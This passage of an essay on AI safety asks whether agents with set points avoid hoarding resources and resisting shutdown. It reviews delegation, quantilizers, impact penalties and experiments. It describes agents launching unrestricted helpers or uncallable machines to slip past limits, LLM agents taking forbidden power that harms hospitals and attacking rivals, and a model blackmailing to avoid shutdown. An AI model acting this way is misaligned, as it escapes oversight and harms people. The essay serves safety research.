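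Pihlakas's other reply was that the main agent is responsible for what its helper does, and that people will hold it accountable. This affects the robot's choice only if its reward includes a penalty for the helper's actions. Suppose the penalty for serious harm is 1,000, but people trace such harm to the robot only 1 percent of the time. The expected penalty is then 10, so the robot would still launch a harmful helper that saved it 20. Switching the robot off as a punishment wouldn't deter it either if it gives no weight to what happens after shutdown.

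### Which restraints a helper inherits

Whether an agent's restraint survives delegation depends on where it comes from.

| Source of restraint | Example | What happens when a helper takes over |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | More than eight parts on the shelf counts as a deviation | The restraint remains if the helper gets the whole goal |
| Limited search or effort | The agent accepts the first plan that is good enough | The restraint disappears if the helper searches more thoroughly |
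| Burdens on the agent | Each trip drains the agent's battery | The restraint disappears unless the helper's work also affects the agent's variables |

If a limit is part of the robot's goal, the robot has its own reason to pass that limit on to a helper. If the helper put 20 parts on the shelf, that would be 12 too many, and the robot would get a penalty of 144 at every step. But the limit covers only the shelf, so the robot would get no penalty if the helper stacked thousands of parts behind the station.

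An agent may also fail to pass on its whole goal. In the experiments in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a subordinate agent sees only the instruction it receives, not the original task or the main agent's reasoning. The main agent may have left sensitive context out of that instruction. Similarly, if an agent needs only eight spare parts but tells a helper to "fetch spare parts", the helper doesn't know that eight are enough.

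*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for cases in which a safety constraint still appears in the original instructions but no longer governs what the agents do. It proposes that the software keep constraints in a signed record, pass them on to every subagent and check them before critical actions. This should help control helpers that the software tracks, but not a copy that an agent secretly runs on a rented server.

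### Restraint in the choice procedure

Designers can also limit how an agent chooses between actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, using the base probabilities as weights.

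Suppose the robot's base distribution comes from how people at similar stations prepare for winter:

| Action | Base probability | Robot's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 20 |
| Clean the solar panel | 30% | 10 |
| Fetch a spare battery | 19% | 4 |
| Launch a helper without limits | 1% | 0 |

A maximizer would always launch the helper. With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth of the distribution contains the 1 percentage point for launching the helper and 9 of the 19 percentage points for fetching a battery. The robot therefore launches the helper 10 percent of the time and fetches a battery 90 percent of the time, for an average penalty of 3.6. With *q* = 0.5, it launches the helper only 2 percent of the time, but its average penalty rises to about 7.5.

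A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of following the base distribution, even for kinds of harm the designers never considered. With *q* = 0.1, the limit is ten times. Taylor also showed that no other procedure with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. But the guarantee doesn't rule out power-seeking, and Turner and Tadepalli count quantilizers among their retargetable agents.

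As MIRI explains, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is "bizarre" under the base distribution. If only one person in a million would launch the unlimited helper, the robot with *q* = 0.1 launches it once in 100,000 times. But designers might base the distribution on what today's AI agents do, and these agents often launch helpers. If launching an unlimited helper made up 10 percent of the distribution and ranked best, the robot would launch one every time.

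Quantilizers are also less safe when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose building a helper takes ten ordinary steps, such as ordering a motor, and people take each step half the time, independently of the others. They then complete all ten about once in 1,000 tries. A robot that quantilizes over whole plans with *q* = 0.5 at most doubles that chance. If it instead quantilizes each step separately, and the step toward a helper always ranks best, it always builds the helper.

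Choosing between whole plans would avoid this, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of possible situations, as Jobst Heitzig and colleagues point out in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024). They prefer to avoid utility functions altogether, because they suspect nobody can write one that is safe to maximize. Their agents instead try to satisfy constraints, called aspirations, like the shopping agent that Dima and colleagues asked to buy ten pieces of fruit.

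An aspiration-based agent can choose a cautious action that falls short of its aspiration if it balances that action with another. Suppose the robot's aspiration is an expected charge of 60 percent, but the most cautious action would give it 50. It can take that action with probability 2/3 and otherwise take one that gives it 80, for an average of 60.

One measure of caution that Dima and colleagues suggest is "disordering potential", which is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If nothing else is uncertain and the agent could bring about any of eight futures, its disordering potential is 3 bits, and with 1,024 futures it is 10 bits. An agent that prefers a low disordering potential has a reason to avoid situations in which it could launch a powerful helper, even if it doesn't intend to launch one. But the measure also counts harmless variety. If the robot's model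 of the world includes the order of the six parts on its shelf, the 720 possible orders account for about 9.5 bits.

Heitzig and colleagues want designers to write the decision procedure themselves instead of letting it emerge from training. But an agent with a fixed procedure could write a different program. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might cause others to maximize something, and they leave a rule against this for later work. Still, their approach suggests a safer way to delegate, since an agent could give each helper a range of acceptable results instead of something to maximize. For example, a helper told to bring between four and eight parts can stop once it has brought four.

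### Limits on total holdings and side effects

Pihlakas suggests that designers could include goals such as low impact in the same formula as an agent's other set points. In the supply example, a robot that could store units without burden had no reason to stop. If its designers add a penalty equal to the square of any excess over 20 units across everything it holds, the robot stops at 20, because a 21st unit would reduce its expected loss by only about 0.00005 and add a penalty of 1.

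But the robot could give the next thousand units to a helper. The robot would still hold only 20, and the helper could bring it more whenever the supply failed. The designers might then also count everything the robot can order its helpers to hand over. In that case, the robot could program the helper to make the deliveries and then give up its own power to order the helper around. The units would no longer count as the robot's, but it would still get them when it needed them. The limit would therefore give the robot a reason to create a machine that it can't call back.

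Designers could avoid the question of ownership by penalizing changes in the world, whoever causes them. If the robot has a set point for the number of parts in the depot, it gets a penalty when its helper empties the shelves. But it also gets a penalty when a technician takes ten parts for a repair, so it has a reason to lock the technician out.

A better rule would count only the difference the robot has made, by comparing what the depot contains with what it would contain if the robot had done nothing. The penalty depends on when the comparison starts. Suppose the robot launches a helper that removes ten parts a month. If the designers ask each month what would have happened if the robot had done nothing that month, the robot gets no penalty after the launch, because it is already doing nothing. If they compare the depot with what it would contain had the robot never acted, the shortage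 counts as ten parts after one month and 120 after a year.

The second comparison covers the helper without penalizing the robot for repairs that would have happened anyway. But it also counts people's responses to the robot. If the depot's manager orders fewer parts because the robot has made the station more reliable, the robot gets a penalty for the smaller stock, so it has a reason to make the manager order more.

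## Experiments with artificial agents

The robot that gets the depot's manager to order more parts plans perfectly and has exactly the goal its designers wrote down. Real agents have to learn what to do from experience, and may learn it badly. Researchers have trained many agents with set points, but most of the experiments test only regulation, which is whether an agent can keep its variables near their targets. Most experiments that let agents take far more than they need, or refuse to risk their own end, use language models without set points.

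### Learning when to stop eating

In the gridworld benchmarks by Pihlakas, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains food and, in some versions, water, predators or gold. It senses how full its stomach is and loses points when it is too empty or too full. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) and tried three kinds of neural network with each. Each agent trained from scratch for about a million steps and then faced 100 test episodes of 400 steps. Pihlakas repeated this 100 times for each benchmark.

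For comparison, Pihlakas tested an agent that moved at random, an agent that followed hand-written rules, and the small language model GPT-4o mini, which had one practice episode and one test episode. The table gives average scores when the grid's layout changed between episodes.

| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.9 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
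| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.7 to −91.6 | About −92.3 | About −92.3 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.1 to −184.4 | About −184.6 | About −184.6 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Share one patch of food | −87.45 | −81.8 to −87.3 | −88.9 to −90.1 | −89.0 to −89.4 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

DQN did as well as the hand-written rules when more food was always better. When it also had to stop eating, it did no better than random movement, although the hand-written rules show that the task is possible. Using the same layout for training and testing raised its best score only to −72.91.

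The scores combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so we can't tell whether the agents starved or ate too much. Either way, a penalty for excess restrains an agent only if the agent learns to respond to it. The result can't show whether these agents would hoard food or resist shutdown, because they can store food only in their bodies and nobody can switch them off. The benchmarks test regulation, and one also tests sharing.

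In another benchmark, which comes closer to testing acquisition, agents score points for eating food that grows back more slowly when little is left. The random agent scored 9.04, more than any learner and far more than the hand-written rules (0.64), because it took so long to find food that the food had spread across the grid. But agents in this benchmark aim to eat as much as possible, so the results show how maximizers use up a supply, not how set-point agents do.

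Pihlakas is planning more relevant tests. In one, an agent can create two kinds of helper, one with suitable goals and one that maximizes without limit, and has to learn to create only the first kind. Another checks whether an agent will seize a better reward at another agent's expense.

### One learner or several

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) rewarded DQN for each reduction in Keramati and Gutkin's drive, and it learned to reach a range of set points reliably. The different reward may explain why DQN succeeded here and failed in Pihlakas's benchmarks, but the two environments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

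The main experiment compared a single learner with a group of learners that share one body. Each agent had four internal variables, all with a set point of 5, and four resources that lay in different parts of a grid. The single learner got one reward for reducing its total drive. The modular agent had a separate learner for each variable, rewarded only for that variable, and chose the action with the highest total value across the four. The modular agent learned well with almost no random exploration, probably because a learner seeking one resource also took the others to new places. The single learner needed a long period of random moves to do as well.

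Halfway through the 30,000 training steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one variable at 20, so the agent could no longer correct it. The modular agent kept its other three variables near their set points, while the single learner lost control of them and didn't clearly recover.

The unfamiliar reading may have disrupted the single learner's behavior, but the learner's drive function probably contributed too. When one variable is stuck 15 units above its set point, reducing another deviation from 2 to 1 earns a reward of only about 0.03, instead of 3. The single learner got almost no reward for meeting its other needs, while each module still got its full reward. An unreachable set point can make an agent neglect its other needs even when the agent can't affect the variable that is stuck.

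This experiment also tests only regulation. The resources never ran out, so the agents had no reason to store any. The agents used a discount factor of 0.5, because the single learner did best with it, so a shortage ten steps away counted for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Agents tuned for steady regulation may seem modest only because they give little weight to the future.

### Simulated bodies and robots

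Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents control whole bodies and have to reach their food. The agents learn to move from their drives alone, so movement is an instrumental goal for them. Similar agents have learned from images, and the method also works on real robots. An agent could also learn to guard a depot from its drives, though that is very different from learning to walk.

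Some designs make survival the goal. Laurencon and colleagues mention a model by Yoshida in which the agent maximizes its probability of surviving over several steps. In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), the internal variable is the agent's health, and the agent learns how its social partners respond to its actions. It then compares actions by their predicted effect on its health and remaining life. An agent like this would suit a shutdown test better than one that only balances food and water, because staying in operation is nearly its final goal.

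### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) removed the grid and had language models regulate variables by typing numbers. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps each. At each step, the model read the current level, its latest rewards and the full history, then chose how much to consume. The level also rose or fell at random. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, and once the level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of deviation.

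Both models mostly succeeded with one variable. With two independent variables, they often did well at first and then pushed one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both for about 40 steps, then let the second rise until it was more than 220 units too high. In another, it consumed 15 units at step 31 and, with a few interruptions, kept raising the amount by 5 until it was consuming 325. The variable ended the run 10,978 units above its target of 100.

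Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs rather than overall failure rates. In a related post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern because the failures start at different steps and affect different variables. They add that a model usually doesn't recover once it has gone wrong.

The excess served no purpose, so this behavior isn't evidence of instrumental reasoning, though it looks like a maximizer's. At step 99, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for consuming and lost almost 110,000 for being above its target. A model that maximized its points would have stayed in range. The prompt described supplies as unlimited, so the model didn't need a reserve, and it could store things only in the variable that carried the penalty. It also had no rivals and no off switch.

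The regular increases of 5 suggest a simpler explanation, that the model may have continued the pattern in its own earlier answers instead of responding to its readings. Pihlakas and Kuriakose include this among their hypotheses. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or that training may have taught them to add up goals in a way that lets them neglect one.

This failure is still a safety problem, because the argument that a satisfied agent stops holds only if the agent's behavior follows its set points. If the weather station robot ran on a model that failed this way, it might empty the depot without any reason to.

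The two models are much weaker than those of 2026, so newer ones may well do better. A test with two, four and eight variables would show whether the problem grows with the number of set points.

### Coupling one agent's drive to another's

An agent that regulates its own variables perfectly may still leave other agents' needs unmet. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested what would make such an agent share. In their simplest simulation, an agent called the Possessor can eat food or pass it to a Partner that can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. Without food, high energy has a 10 percent chance of becoming low at each step, and the run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

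Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One had only its own drive. Another could also see the Partner's energy. A third couldn't see it, but had half of the Partner's drive added to its own. The last had the added drive and could also see the Partner's energy.

Only the two versions with the added drive learned to share. The Possessor that could see the Partner's hunger but whose drive did not include it let the Partner starve, even though it would have lost very little by sharing. Each time the Possessor passed food, it had a 10 percent chance of falling to low energy, and it could eat at the next step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the expected loss is about 0.003, whereas feeding a hungry Partner reduces the combined drive by about 1.5.

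The result also bears on shutdown, although Yoshida and Man didn't set out to test that. The run ended if the Partner starved, so the Possessor had to pass food to keep itself running. The version that could see the Partner's energy still didn't pass any. This fits the prediction that a drive-reduction agent whose needs are met has no reason to stay on, but the evidence is weak because the agent may never have learned that the run would end if the Partner starved.

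The agents also came to share food in a corridor, where the Possessor had to carry it to the Partner, and on an open field, where an agent that ran out of energy couldn't move until the other fed it. In a harder version of the corridor, the Possessor had to work out the Partner's energy from outward signs, which it learned to read by studying its own. In this version, the pair lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps with the added drive and about 350 without it.

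Coupling gives an agent a concern for others that the robot with three ranges didn't have, but only for the partners its designers include. It can also increase the total amount an agent takes. The Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy kept the Partner well by giving it more food than it needed. These experiments don't test hoarding, because the agents could carry only one piece of food at a time.

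### Survival simulations

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) measured whether agents take more than they need. Four copies of a language model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid that yields 10 units at a time. Their prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people. In two of the three settings, the agents start with enough power to last the whole game.

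Some of the 11 models tapped the grid anyway. In the setting with the most power, the four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B did so an average of 19.7 times per run, which gave them about 197 units, though all four together needed only about 52 for the whole game. When power was scarce, they tapped the grid 31.3 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never did so in either setting. Hardly any model gave power to another.

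This is strong evidence that agents with a limited need can still acquire more than they need. Once an agent has enough power for 13 turns, extra power doesn't help it achieve its goal. But the agents had no set points and lost nothing by holding a surplus, so they resembled agents with capped utility. The models also behaved very differently from one another with the same goal and prompt, so their training must have strongly affected their behavior.

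Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the models that had tapped the grid most an internal "guilt" variable, which rose each time they tapped it, and a "satisfaction" variable, which rose when they shared power or joined the others. When either variable passed a threshold, the agent's next input included a sentence describing the feeling. When power was scarce, Qwen tapped the grid 6.9 times per run with these variables, compared with 20.8 times when the researchers put the moral instructions in its prompt instead. But when power was plentiful, the instructions worked better for both models.

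Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. The agents lived on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. They died if their energy ran out. Once energy was abundant and the population had reached its limit, agents based on GPT-4.1 mini settled in the energy-rich areas, while those based on GPT-4o kept exploring. Neither model had a set point, but the GPT-4.1 mini agents still behaved like the satisfied agent that stops.

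In another experiment, two agents with little energy stood side by side in a world with no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 percent. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition.

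Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial. This tests whether an agent will risk death for a task, not whether it lets people switch it off.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests a threat closer to shutdown, in which an agent's company will dismiss it after consecutive losses. The agent does its job properly under normal conditions but misbehaves under this threat. Pihlakas and colleagues also cite research by Anthropic on a language model that blackmails a person when faced with shutdown. Internal activity that represents desperation helped cause the blackmail. Training may therefore give language models a tendency to protect themselves, whatever set points a designer writes into the prompt. Neither study tests whether set points would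 weaken this tendency.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the claim about set-point agents needs agents that have set points, can store a surplus outside their bodies, and can affect an off switch. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these features.

| Study | Set points | Can the agent store a surplus? | Can it affect its own ending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pihlakas | Yes | Only in its body | No off switch |
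| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | Yes | Only in the regulated variable | No |
| Dulberg and colleagues | Yes | Only in its body | No |
| Yoshida and Man | Yes | One piece of food at most | Yes, by eating and sharing |
| Mohammadi and Yavari | No | Yes, without a penalty | Yes, by getting power |
| Masumori and Ikegami | No | Yes, without a penalty | Yes, by getting energy and avoiding danger |

Other experiments include some of the relevant features. Ciceri, Kelemen and Sprekeler's agents could build up reserves in their bodies, and those of Cullen, Thornley and colleagues could delay their own shutdown. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated animals that need energy and company. Signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin shift the animals' set points as conditions change.

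A small grid would be enough to combine these parts. The agent would have variables that run down, a shed where it could pile up supplies, and a radio receiver through which its owner could switch it off. Researchers would then vary five things:

| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Number of drives | One, two or five |
| Supply risk | No failures, short failures, or occasional long ones |
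| Penalty for storing a unit | 0, 0.001 or 1 |
| Set-point drift | None, random changes, or edits by the owner |
| Value of the time after shutdown | Nothing counts, only the last deviation counts, or all later deviations count |

This makes 243 combinations, or 4,860 training runs if researchers train 20 agents on each. Pihlakas has already done more than 16,000 runs of about a million steps each, so the experiment is easily feasible.

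Researchers should measure how many resources an agent holds beyond what it needs under present conditions, and how much it will give up to avoid being shut down. To test the second, they could send the off signal by radio and let the agent choose between a short road and a longer one without reception, then lengthen the second road until the agent stops taking it. They would need to repeat this on days when no off signal is due, in case the agent prefers the longer road for some other reason. They should also test the agent both when its needs are met and when they aren't, because a drive-reduction agent should resist shutdown only when its needs are unmet.

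In such a small world, researchers can calculate the best behavior exactly and compare the agents with it. This would help to distinguish agents that store supplies as insurance from agents that fail to regulate, like the models in BioBlue. Agents storing for insurance should adjust how much they store to the supply risk and the storage penalty, while agents that fail to regulate would keep accumulating regardless.

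Some technical choices could settle the result in advance. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agents would store almost nothing. If the supply hardly ever fails in training, they can't learn to prepare for failure. If researchers keep the software's default treatment of shutdown, they will test only the first of the three shutdown settings.

Language models would need a version of the experiment that describes the set points, the supply risk and the off switch in the prompt. Researchers should run it with and without the set points to find out how much of any resistance comes from the models' training. They should also vary the framing, since one sentence about a game greatly changed GPT-4o's behavior.

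Both versions need maximizers in the same world for comparison. If the set-point agents stored much less than the maximizers and gave up much less to stay on, even when supply was risky and storage carried no penalty, that would be strong evidence for the claim. If they differed from the maximizers only when storage carried a penalty, the penalty would explain most of the difference.
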